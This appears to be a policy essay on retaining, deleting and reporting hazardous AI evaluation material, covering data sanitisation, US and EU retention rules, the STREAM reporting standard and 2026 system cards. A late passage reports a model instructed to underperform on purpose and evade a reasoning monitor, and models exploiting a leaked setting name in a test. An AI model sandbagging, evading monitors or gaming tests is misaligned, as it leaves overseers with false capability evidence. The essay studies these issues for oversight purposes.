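A developer has to guard a hazardous transcript or modified model for as long as a copy exists. Deleting the material removes that need only if the developer finds every copy. Deletion also destroys evidence that auditors or the developer's own staff might need later.

### Where copies survive

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until other data overwrites them. By then, training software, backup systems and people may have made more copies.

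| Place | What can survive there | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Versions of a modified model saved during training | Keep a register of every saved copy and of any model trained from it |
| Adapters | A small file that turns the ordinary model into the modified one | Delete it along with the full weights |
| Backups | Everything that was on the system that day | Wait for the backup to expire, or destroy its encryption key |
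| Logs | Questions, reference answers and responses | Delete the entries, including those held by outside services |
| Graders' devices | Downloads, notes and emails | Wipe the devices, or keep the material off them from the start |
| Contractors' accounts | Drafts, rejected questions and shared folders | Recover or delete the files before closing the account |

Instead of changing a model's weights, a developer can train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and store it in a separate file. This file is easy to overlook because it is small. An adapter 0.5% of the size of gpt-oss-120b, for example, would take up about 325 megabytes. Anyone who found it could download the original model and combine the two.

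Backups can preserve material after staff delete the original. If a developer makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 90 days, a transcript that staff delete on 1 March can survive until the end of May. Logs are worse because they can hold many copies of the most sensitive material. In the imaginary biology test, the developer's software sends each reference answer to the grading model 200 times, so the logs could still hold 200 copies of every answer after staff delete the answer key.

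*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's guidance on destroying data, presumes that an organisation knows where its sensitive information is. The July draft warned that an organisation without this knowledge would probably lose control of some of the devices holding the information. Knowing where hazardous test material is stored is likely to be the hardest part of deleting it. In July 2026, OpenAI overlooked a checkpoint even while it was urgently locking down the family of models the checkpoint belonged to.

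### Overwriting, shredding and destroying the key

NIST published the final version of its guidance on media sanitisation in September 2025, replacing a version from 2014. NIST defines sanitisation as a process that makes it infeasible to get at the data "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. A government laboratory may be able to recover data that the buyer of a second-hand laptop could not.

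Cyber Compliance Watch, a secondary guide to the standard, describes three levels. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, which protects against casual attempts to recover the data. "Purge" uses stronger techniques meant to prevent recovery even in a laboratory. "Destroy" makes the device unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

Overwriting data on a flash drive may leave the old data intact, because the drive spreads its writes across many memory cells to avoid wearing any of them out, and the new data may land in a different place. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, reports that the new guidance warns that organisations risk accidental disclosure if they only clear modern drives, whether magnetic or flash.

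Shredding avoids this problem, but it is wasteful if the drive also holds other people's work, and it does nothing about copies elsewhere. Cryptographic erasure, one of the purge techniques, can deal with many copies at once:

1. Before anyone saves the material, the developer creates a random key and uses it only for that test.
2. The storage system encrypts everything it writes with this key, including the backups.
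3. To delete the material, staff erase every copy of the key.
4. The encrypted data stays where it is, but nobody can read it any more.

A typical encryption key is 256 bits long, which gives about 10^77 possible values, so a thief can't find it by guessing. The key takes up only 32 bytes, so erasing it is much quicker than overwriting a 1.5-terabyte model.

Erasing material by destroying its encryption key fails if a copy of the key survives or if anyone saved the material unencrypted, as when a grader pastes a reference answer into an email. A developer that uses one key for all its research can't erase a single test without losing everything else. Developers have to set up the encryption and keys correctly before the test begins, because encrypting a drive afterwards may leave readable traces of earlier files.

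According to NIST's announcement, the new guidance widens the range of keys that organisations may use for this purpose and adds advice on wiping them. It also clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages. This matters to developers that rent their computers, because they can't shred the cloud company's drives and, if the cloud company manages the keys, they have to trust it to erase them.

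For other techniques, NIST refers organisations to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard they have approved. *Storage Security Shake Up*, a presentation from the storage industry association SNIA, listed separate guidance on sanitising cloud and virtual storage as still under development.

### What an outsider can check

Blancco, another seller of erasure software, explains that the new guidance distinguishes verification, which confirms that the erasure finished successfully, from validation, which confirms that it removed the target data. The organisation should also complete a certificate for each device, with details such as its serial number and the method used.

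An outside inspector can verify the destruction by matching the serial number on the certificate to the drive, trying to recover data from the drive, or watching it go into a shredder. Before the destruction, the inspector can also hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash of the model that the developer tested. A match would confirm that the drive held that model and not a harmless substitute.

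None of these checks can prove that no other copy exists. An inspector also can't tell from a key's deletion record whether someone copied the key first. Some security hardware is designed never to release the keys it creates, which makes a deletion record much more convincing if the inspector also examined how the developer set up the hardware.

An inspector would therefore learn more by arriving before the test than after it. They could see which systems can receive the file, who can export it and where the backups go, which would give them a reasonable basis for judging whether the deletion was complete. If they came only for the deletion, they would have to rely on the developer's list of copies.

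### The toxic molecules of 2022

Even complete deletion does not remove what people have learned. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they used a drug-discovery model to seek out toxicity and generated thousands of potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours. They wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but could not delete the knowledge of how to recreate them. They did not say in that remark that they had erased any.

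Their point is strongest for material that is easy to recreate. Erasing the list would have stopped a thief from taking it, but anyone with a similar model and the same idea could have produced another in an afternoon. An answer key checked by a specialist takes much longer to make, so deleting it would set an attacker back further. Deleting a modified version of a closed model would also set outsiders back, but the developer's staff may be able to rebuild it quickly.

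### The case for keeping it

A developer that wants to repeat a test needs the questions, the grader material, the prompts, the settings and the exact model version. It doesn't need the old outputs, but without them it would struggle to explain why a second run gave a different score.

Old outputs are more useful for comparisons with later models, because grading methods change. Suppose last year's model scored 60% and a new one, graded with new software, scores 66%. If the new software gives the old transcripts 65%, the real improvement is only about one percentage point. A developer that had deleted the transcripts would have to run the old model again, or report a six-point rise that came mostly from more generous grading.

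Investigations provide the best evidence for keeping transcripts, because problems can take a long time to surface. Anthropic discovered its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police more than two months after the model sent it. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it probably would not have found the tip in its own records. When Anthropic searched its contractors' unfiltered exchanges, the earliest were at least 11 months old, so a six-month limit would already have removed many of them. These two cases suggest that keeping transcripts for less than a year is risky, although the material in both was mostly less hazardous than a graded virology transcript.

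Auditors also need the transcripts. When a company reports a low score, an auditor can use them to check whether the model lacked the knowledge or the grading software misread its answers. Without transcripts, the auditor can only check the arithmetic.

### The case for deleting it

Outsiders or insiders could steal archived material, and the cumulative risk grows the longer a developer keeps it. If the chance of theft were a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% over five years and 10% over ten. The real annual figure is unknown and probably varies a lot between organisations.

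The potential loss also grows the longer a developer keeps material. A developer that runs one hazardous test every three months would eventually hold four sets of material if it kept each for a year, 20 if it kept each for five years, and 40 if it kept each for ten. Staff also leave, and their replacements may not know what an old folder contains or why someone restricted it.

Stored material can become less or more hazardous with age. A transcript from an old model may become harmless in practice once anyone can download a better model. But Lewis and colleagues warn that information can become more hazardous as techniques get cheaper, and this also applies to archives. A correct procedure that nobody could afford to carry out in 2026 might be affordable for a small group by 2036. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that old material is safe because the model that produced it is out of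 date.

### Choosing for each kind of material

The main options are to delete the material immediately, keep it for a fixed time, or put it in sealed storage. Sealed storage here means an encrypted archive, disconnected from everyday systems, that no one person can open. For example, a developer could split the key among five people so that any three of them can open the archive. If two people lost their parts, the other three could still open it, and a thief would have to obtain three parts.

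Sealing encrypts the material and keeps the key, while cryptographic erasure destroys the key. OpenAI, for example, encrypted its July 2026 research prototype instead of deleting it.

The defaults below are a judgement based on how easily someone could recreate each kind of material and who might need it again. They are not an established standard.

| Material | Immediate deletion | Fixed period | Sealed storage | Sensible default |
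|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | Later models can't take the same test | Works while the test is in use | Suits a retired test that an auditor may question | Keep while in use, then seal; delete rejected drafts at once |
| Grader material | Nobody can check the old scores | Allows corrections to the answer key | Can keep answers apart from questions | Treat like test items, but with a separate encryption key |
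| Elicited outputs | Rules out regrading and most investigations | Gives errors time to surface | Suits a random sample and any disputed answers | Keep for about a year, seal a sample, delete the rest |
| Modified models | Removes the most dangerous item, but a repeat test needs new training | Allows follow-up tests | Preserves evidence after an incident | Delete once the results are final, unless an investigation needs the model |

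Modified models are the best candidates for early deletion because they are the most dangerous and the developer can usually make another, provided it keeps the training data and code. The new model won't be identical, but it should be close enough for most follow-up tests.

Deleting everything except the scores immediately makes sense in a few designs, such as the isolated environment that *Double Blind Evals* proposes. But if the scores look wrong, nobody can check the deleted material to find out why.

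### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish certain documents. The largest developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not specify when the five years begin, though the natural reading is that they begin on the date of publication.

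This duty covers documents, not the raw outputs behind them. If a developer drafts a report that includes a hazardous transcript and then redacts the transcript, it must keep the original passage. If the transcript was never in the draft, this rule does not require the developer to keep it. A developer that wants to reduce the amount of hazardous material it holds therefore has a reason to leave transcripts out of its drafts.

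SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company might break this rule by falsely announcing that it had destroyed a dangerous model, but probably not if it had honestly overlooked a checkpoint, because the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) has almost the same wording on redaction as California's law, including the five-year period, and also covers only information removed from published documents.

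The amendment allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It lists the violations that carry these penalties, such as failing to publish a compliant document or to report an incident. Failing to keep the unredacted information is not explicitly on the list, so it is unclear how the state would punish a developer that broke only that rule.

An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have required large developers to record the specific tests they used and the results, in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The final version dropped this requirement, which had a scientific purpose but would also have made developers keep detailed records of their most hazardous tests,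 and possibly the test items themselves, for many years.

### The EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It is voluntary because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

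The code has the longest retention period of these texts. Companies that sign it must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least 10 years after putting the model on the market. The rule does not require them to keep every transcript, and it sets no clear end date for a prototype they never release.

Signatories must keep documentation of the relevant information about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The documentation must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. Only documentation is required, but a company may find it hard to describe an output properly without keeping the original.

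Another part of the code requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model. The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and raw outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. The signatory may redact the report only if national security law requires it, so the office could receive copies of hazardous answers that the signatory can't delete.

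If 10% of the transcripts in an evaluation contained a grading error, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one such transcript, while fifty would have a chance of more than 99%. The AI Office's power to request more samples is therefore important, but the code sets no minimum period for keeping the remaining transcripts. A company that deleted them early might be unable to answer a later request.

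Under a separate rule for weights, signatories must protect a model until they publish its weights or the weights are "securely deleted", according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code's definition of a model generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, so this duty should extend to helpful-only models. But the glossary does not define secure deletion. The code also exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download, without specifying how to treat an older model that is weaker overall than the downloadable one but still better at virology.

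The public version of a signatory's report can be much shorter because the company may remove information to protect its safeguards, security or commercial secrets. Unlike California's law, the code does not explicitly require the company to describe each removal.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must keep | Minimum period | Raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Information redacted from published documents | Five years | Only if the unredacted document contained them |
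| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Five years | The same |
| EU code: evaluations | Voluntary | Detailed descriptions and results | 10 years after release | No period set |
| EU code: serious incidents | Voluntary | Documentation of the incident | Five years from the document or incident, whichever is later | A description is enough |

A lawsuit or an official investigation may legally require a company to keep material it had scheduled for deletion. Government testers have less freedom to delete, because US agencies may destroy federal records only by following procedures set out in law. In their draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advised the owners of information systems to consult their records officers before erasing anything.

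### Published rules on deletion

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's law and the EU code. The document covers encryption, access and logging, but it sets no retention period or deletion rule for test items, answer keys, transcripts or modified models. OpenAI may have such rules internally. Record keeping was a known topic, since METR's (2025) outline for developers' safety frameworks includes a heading for it.

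No other developer and no outside evaluator appears to have published a schedule for retaining or deleting hazardous test material. This is weak evidence about what they do in private, since companies rarely publish their full security procedures.

The gap is probably more serious for outside evaluators. The record-keeping rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code apply to companies that develop or supply models, not to organisations that only test them. An evaluator's contract with a developer therefore mostly determines how long it keeps the developer's transcripts and whether it has to prove that it deleted them. Publishing the contract's retention clause would let outsiders see how long the evidence behind a safety claim will exist, without revealing anything hazardous.

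## What public reports say in place of the raw material

Most people who want to check a claim about a dangerous capability will never see a test item, an answer key or a transcript, so they have to rely on the model report, also called a system card, that the developer publishes with a new model. The report can instead include scores with a margin of error, experts' scores on the same test, a redacted sample question, a description of the method, an overall judgement of the risk, and an attestation from an outsider who has seen more of the material.

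An invented report by McCaslin and colleagues shows how much these substitutes can convey. In it, a model looks well behind human experts on a biology test or slightly ahead of them, depending on the method. The model averages 47.3% (95% confidence interval 42.1% to 52.5%), while 15 experts average 62%, but its best run reaches 68.8%. When the testers give it extra supporting software, more time and five attempts at each question, and count only the best attempt, it averages 63.7%. A reader given only the first score would miss this, and none of the other figures would help anyone build a weapon.

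### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum based its tiers on discussions with experts, and the tiers reflect preliminary thinking among its member companies. Under these tiers, information should spread more widely only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
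| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general methods, background of human participants, models tested*, sample tasks*, how the evaluators calculated the results*, main findings*, limitations, and the full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers | Complete threat models* (accounts of who might cause harm and how), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results*, elicitation methods in outline* |
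| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as the evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses of a model*, training data, private test sets |

The Forum marks eight of its 18 entries with an asterisk to show that the information may move to another tier depending on the results. For example, a report should normally name the models tested, but the Forum advises against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk.

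With this flexibility, an omission can itself reveal something. If a developer usually publishes a sample answer but leaves it out of one report, readers may guess that the model did alarmingly well. The developer could reduce this problem by deciding before the test which details to publish and making exceptions only for serious surprises.

Many of the Forum's experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was not enough agreement to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that a developer might publish how many hours it spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

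Readers need to know how testers tried to raise a model's score, because a low score may only mean that the testers did not try very hard. But describing what raised the score also tells attackers what to try. The risk depends on the method. A public report could safely say that testers gave the model a library of papers, which an attacker would think of anyway, but it could not safely include a prompt that reliably gets past refusals, which could save an attacker weeks.

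### A yoghurt question in three tiers

Suppose making yoghurt were a dangerous capability, and a developer had written 48 questions about failed batches. One describes a cook who heats milk to 85°C, stirs in a spoonful of live yoghurt straight away and keeps the mixture warm overnight. In the morning it is still liquid, and the model has to explain why. The reference answer is that the hot milk killed the bacteria, so the cook should have let it cool to about 43°C first.

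In the public report, the developer could state that the test has 48 open-ended questions about troubleshooting in food microbiology, and give the model's and the experts' scores. It could also print the sample question without the ingredients and temperatures, saying only that a cook heats one ingredient, adds another and waits overnight, but the mixture stays liquid.

Trusted networks could learn that novices usually fail because they get the temperature wrong, which is part of the threat model. They could also learn that the model was good at spotting temperature errors but poor at spotting contamination. The complete questions and answers would stay private, as would any trick the testers discovered, such as claiming to be a dairy inspector to get the model to answer everything.

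Readers can't tell from the redacted question how easy the original is. Anyone who makes yoghurt at home could answer the full version, but the redacted one might look like a question for a specialist. The developer should therefore tell readers how difficult the sample is compared with the rest of the test. The redaction might also fail, since an experienced cook could guess that a warm mixture left overnight is yoghurt. The developer could check by asking a specialist who has not seen the original to fill in the blanks.

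### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further details that earn full credit. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before publishing it.

| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum requirement | What full credit adds |
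|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | A sample question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the sample is typical of the test |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions the model faced | If these came from a longer test, its length and how the developer chose them |
| Elicitation | 3 | A list of the methods, including prompts and tools | Detailed descriptions, including any training data and limits on computing |
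| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty | The number of test runs |
| Comparison with people or another baseline | 5 | The number of human participants and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer put these on record beforehand |

On each criterion, a report gets one point for full credit, half a point for meeting the minimum and nothing for less. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so a single test need not meet all 28. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it earns full credit on every criterion that applies.

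The rule on sample questions allows a developer to remove major parts of the text, as long as the rest still shows how complex the task is. In the invented report, the redacted sample is harder than 54% of the questions in the test. The yoghurt example lacks this kind of detail. The report itself must also contain all the required information, so a developer that relies on experts' scores published elsewhere gets no credit unless it repeats them.

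STREAM measures reporting quality, so a poor test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely. It also leaves out red teaming and uplift studies. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in the reports it examined. A perfect STREAM score for Anthropic would therefore cover less than half of its biological risk evaluations.

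STREAM is also stricter than the Forum's tiers about elicitation methods. It requires a public list of them even for partial credit, while the Forum puts an outline of them in its second tier. A developer that shared the methods only with trusted networks would need an attestation to meet the standard.

### Showing an outsider the withheld details

Under STREAM, an attestation counts only if the developer confirms in its report that it gave the withheld details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement. The developer then loses no credit for leaving the details out. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this particularly for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards and for sensitive elicitation methods.

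Even their exemplary report depends on secret evidence. In it, an imaginary company tests 12 threat scenarios that it can't describe publicly, and counts the results as important evidence that the model does not belong in a higher risk category. Six government biosecurity experts consider these tests and the published ones, then confirm the company's risk category. The public can't check the scenarios, but it knows that people outside the company considered them.

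An attestation's value depends on what the outside reviewer did. "We reviewed the test and found it sound" is nearly useless. A better statement would include how many questions the reviewer read, who chose them, whether the reviewer saw the answers and transcripts, and what problems they found. If five of the 48 answers in a key are wrong, a reviewer who picks ten questions at random has about a 71% chance of picking at least one with a wrong answer, but the chance could be zero if the developer picks the ten.

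An attestation can also show that a company did not change its thresholds after testing began. In another invented example, the company gives the British and US government institutes its criteria for a higher risk rating before it starts testing. OpenAI could have done the same with the undisclosed thresholds in its gpt-oss study.

### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) appears to be the only published study that grades real reports against STREAM, which all three researchers helped to write. It covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so low marks do not mean that they ignored it.

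For 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, at least one report met the minimum, and for eight of those at least one earned full credit. No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Individual tests were documented less fully than these combined figures suggest. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met five of 19.

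These reports were still among the most detailed of their time. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Anthropic's reporting on biology and chemistry as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed, but found no such reporting for DeepSeek's R1 model.

Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader understood the scores. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement between the models. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, and at the time SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation to use the harder one.

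The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. On one of these, the experts had taken a harder version of the test. The experts' scores were already public, so there was no safety reason to leave them out.

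The Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts. Publishing one redacted question would have made this much clearer, with little risk of contamination. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had published partly redacted questions in a 2024 study, so developers already had an example to follow.

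### Two system cards from September 2026

No one appears to have published a STREAM score for a 2026 report. The comparison below covers the biology sections of two system cards published within days of each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model High but not Critical for biological and chemical risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reaches a similar conclusion. Both companies treat their models as possibly able to help novices make known weapons, but not able to provide the rare expertise needed for new ones.

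| Substitute | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | For every automated test | For the main automated tests, plus experts' ratings from red teaming |
| Uncertainty | No intervals beside the scores in the text | 95% intervals on the charts for two hazardous tests |
| Human baseline | Experts' results on all four tests for the High level | Experts' average on a virology test, and 57 people's results on an RNA design task |
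| Sample question | None | None |
| Elicitation | A general statement, with tools listed for some tests | Tools and limits for the design tasks, but earlier cards for details of the hazardous ones |
| Threshold | Given for each test | Given for each automated test |
| Attestation about withheld details | None | None |

OpenAI's results for the High level show why a report needs more than one score. Astra refused many of the questions, so the company also calculated a score that counted every refusal or evasive answer as correct.

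| Test | Questions | Plain score | Score counting refusals as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the Tacit Knowledge test, the plain score is well below the threshold and the adjusted score is above it. The figures are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and six wrong answers. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, adjusts scores differently, by leaving out refused questions. That would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The plain score has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 12 percentage points because the test has only 60 questions.

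Anthropic relied more on expert opinion and published the scale its experts used. An uplift score of 0 means the model offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 means it offered insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists considered Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Publishing these details revealed nothing hazardous, and STREAM encourages this kind of disclosure.

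Both companies also described some harmless substitute tasks in detail. Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and asked them to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. It named the species of fungus, but not the ten pathogens in its test of evading DNA screening. OpenAI tested Astra on a well-studied human protein and on viruses that infect bacteria. Companies can report such tasks much more fully, but a good result may be weaker evidence about weapons, as OpenAI acknowledged for its tests involving viruses.

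Neither biology section gives a reason for leaving out a sample question. Both companies say that some of their test data are unpublished, which makes contamination less likely. Preventing contamination is a good reason to withhold a whole test, but a weak reason to withhold a single question, which the developer could retire after publishing it. OpenAI replaced two older tests and plans to share more about the new ones as its approach develops.

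The published details let outsiders question the tests without seeing any hazardous material. For example, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observed that, to its knowledge, Anthropic's newest automated test for novel weapons dated from May 2026.

### When a developer claims that its model is safe

Some of the Forum's experts argue that a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous capability than when it reports that the model has one. They reason that outsiders need to be able to check such a claim, and that the results are less hazardous to publish if the claim is true. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the level of risk.

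The second half of this argument is persuasive because underestimating a model's danger can do more harm than overestimating it. A developer that wrongly believes its model is dangerous may add annoying and expensive safeguards it doesn't need, but one that wrongly believes its model is harmless may release it without safeguards that could prevent a catastrophe.

A claim that a model can't do something is also easy to get wrong. Weak elicitation lowers a score, as in the invented STREAM example, and so do refusals, as on the Tacit Knowledge test. A model could also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably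 catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms by choice, but readers have good reason to ask how a developer ruled out deliberate underperformance.

The first half of the argument is weaker, because experts wrote the answer key and it is equally dangerous whatever the model scores. The transcripts may be dangerous too, since a model that cannot replace a leading expert can still be very useful to a novice. Both September cards conclude roughly this. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's higher threshold, but its experts considered the catastrophic scenarios they developed with the model largely feasible. Publishing those scenarios to support the company's judgment would be reckless.

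Developers who claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability therefore need to disclose more, mainly about elicitation, refusals, thresholds and the experts' reasoning. An attestation about the test questions and transcripts is safer than publishing them.

Developers also need to disclose some detail when they report that a model is dangerous. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence for the safeguards more important. If a report only rates a model as dangerous, other developers and governments also learn little about which capabilities to prepare for.

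### What a redaction can hide

In the September cards, companies disclosed several poor tests of their own, even though the usual objection to safety redactions is that they let a company hide such tests. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one would, because the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts and is retiring the test.

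Anthropic disclosed that the automatic grading in its DNA screening test may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not work, and it plans to drop the test. It also updated the software for its virology test, which reversed the ranking of two older models. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but lost by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which suggests that a lead of a few points may not show progress.

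None of these disclosures would help someone make a weapon, and neither would the number of questions, the answer format, the refusal rate or the graders' qualifications. A developer can't plausibly claim to protect the public by withholding such details. Only someone who reads the test can find other faults, such as a wrong reference answer or a question with little relevance to real weapons. For those faults, the objection is strong unless an independent expert has checked the material.

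Redactions can also hide commercial secrets, and the Forum's tiers make this harder to spot because they combine safety and commercial reasons for withholding information. The second tier covers methods that are either proprietary or too sensitive to publish. The third keeps training data private because of possible misuse, attention hazards and commercial concerns. STREAM also doesn't require companies to publish proprietary methods, and companies can provide an attestation instead.

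A company may legitimately keep a trade secret, but it shouldn't present that secrecy as a safety measure. The simplest remedy would be for developers to label every omission as a hazard, a contamination risk or a commercial secret. California's law already requires developers to explain redactions in certain documents, but a sample question that was never in the draft isn't a redaction, so explaining its absence would be voluntary.

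## Releasing hazardous results to vetted researchers or after a delay

A redacted report is enough for most readers, but a scientist who wants to repeat a hazardous experiment needs the data and code. Whoever holds them can share them with vetted researchers only (managed access) or wait until publication is less dangerous. Waiting makes sense if somebody can fix the underlying problem in the meantime, as with most software flaws, but it achieves little for a biological procedure that will still work in 20 years.

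### From application to transfer

Medical repositories use managed access to protect patients' privacy, and a scheme for hazardous data can follow much the same procedure:

1. A researcher applies, giving their name, their employer and what they want to do with the data.
2. The steward, meaning the organisation that looks after the data, confirms who the applicant is. A committee decides whether the purpose is legitimate and really requires this data.
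3. The researcher signs an agreement on how they will use the data, and often their employer signs too.
4. The steward sends the data, or opens an account on a protected computer where the researcher can analyse it.
5. The steward later reviews whether the data still needs protection.

ImmPort, a US repository of immunology data, takes applicants through the first four steps in roughly this order. The fifth matters more for hazardous data because the danger can change over time.

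Once a researcher has the data, the steward relies heavily on the agreement. Stony Brook University's *NIH Controlled-Access Data*, a guide to restricted data from the US National Institutes of Health, lists typical conditions. They cover approved uses, who may open the data, sharing with others, storage, reporting unauthorised access, and whether the researcher must return or destroy the data afterwards.

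Data stewards keep more control when researchers work on a protected computer than when they download the data. O'Neil and Deacy, in *Getting & Managing Data Access*, describe how N3C, a US collection of health records from millions of patients, formally reviews any results before they leave its secure system. Researchers also agree to report a leak within two business days. Although that is quick enough to help a patient whose records have leaked, it is far too slow to recall a hazardous procedure.

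### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen each order for sequences linked to toxins or pathogens. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this kind of redesign to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning.

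The first redesigned toxin sequences got past nearly all the screening. According to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Horvitz and Wittmann took their results to a workshop that October, where Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them that they probably shouldn't distribute the paper.

They kept the work confidential while they and the makers of screening software developed better detection. Early on, the team had to decide whom to tell. They reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be worth including. This rule is sensible because keeping the work secret from such people would give little protection. Secrecy mainly hinders less skilled people, who would also gain the most from finished data.

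*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began. The researchers found that existing screening software could not reliably detect AI-redesigned sequences of hazardous proteins, and that updates greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to still work. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, they generated more than 75,000 variants, and the updated software still missed a small fraction. The researchers tested the designs on computers, so they did not show that the redesigned proteins would be toxic.

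### What IBBIS controls

By the time the paper came out, synthesis companies had widely adopted the updates, which made it safer to publish the general finding. Releasing the data and code was still risky because they could help someone look for the remaining gaps. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes consultations with government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some of them wanted everything made public so that the work could be reproduced, while others urged restraint.

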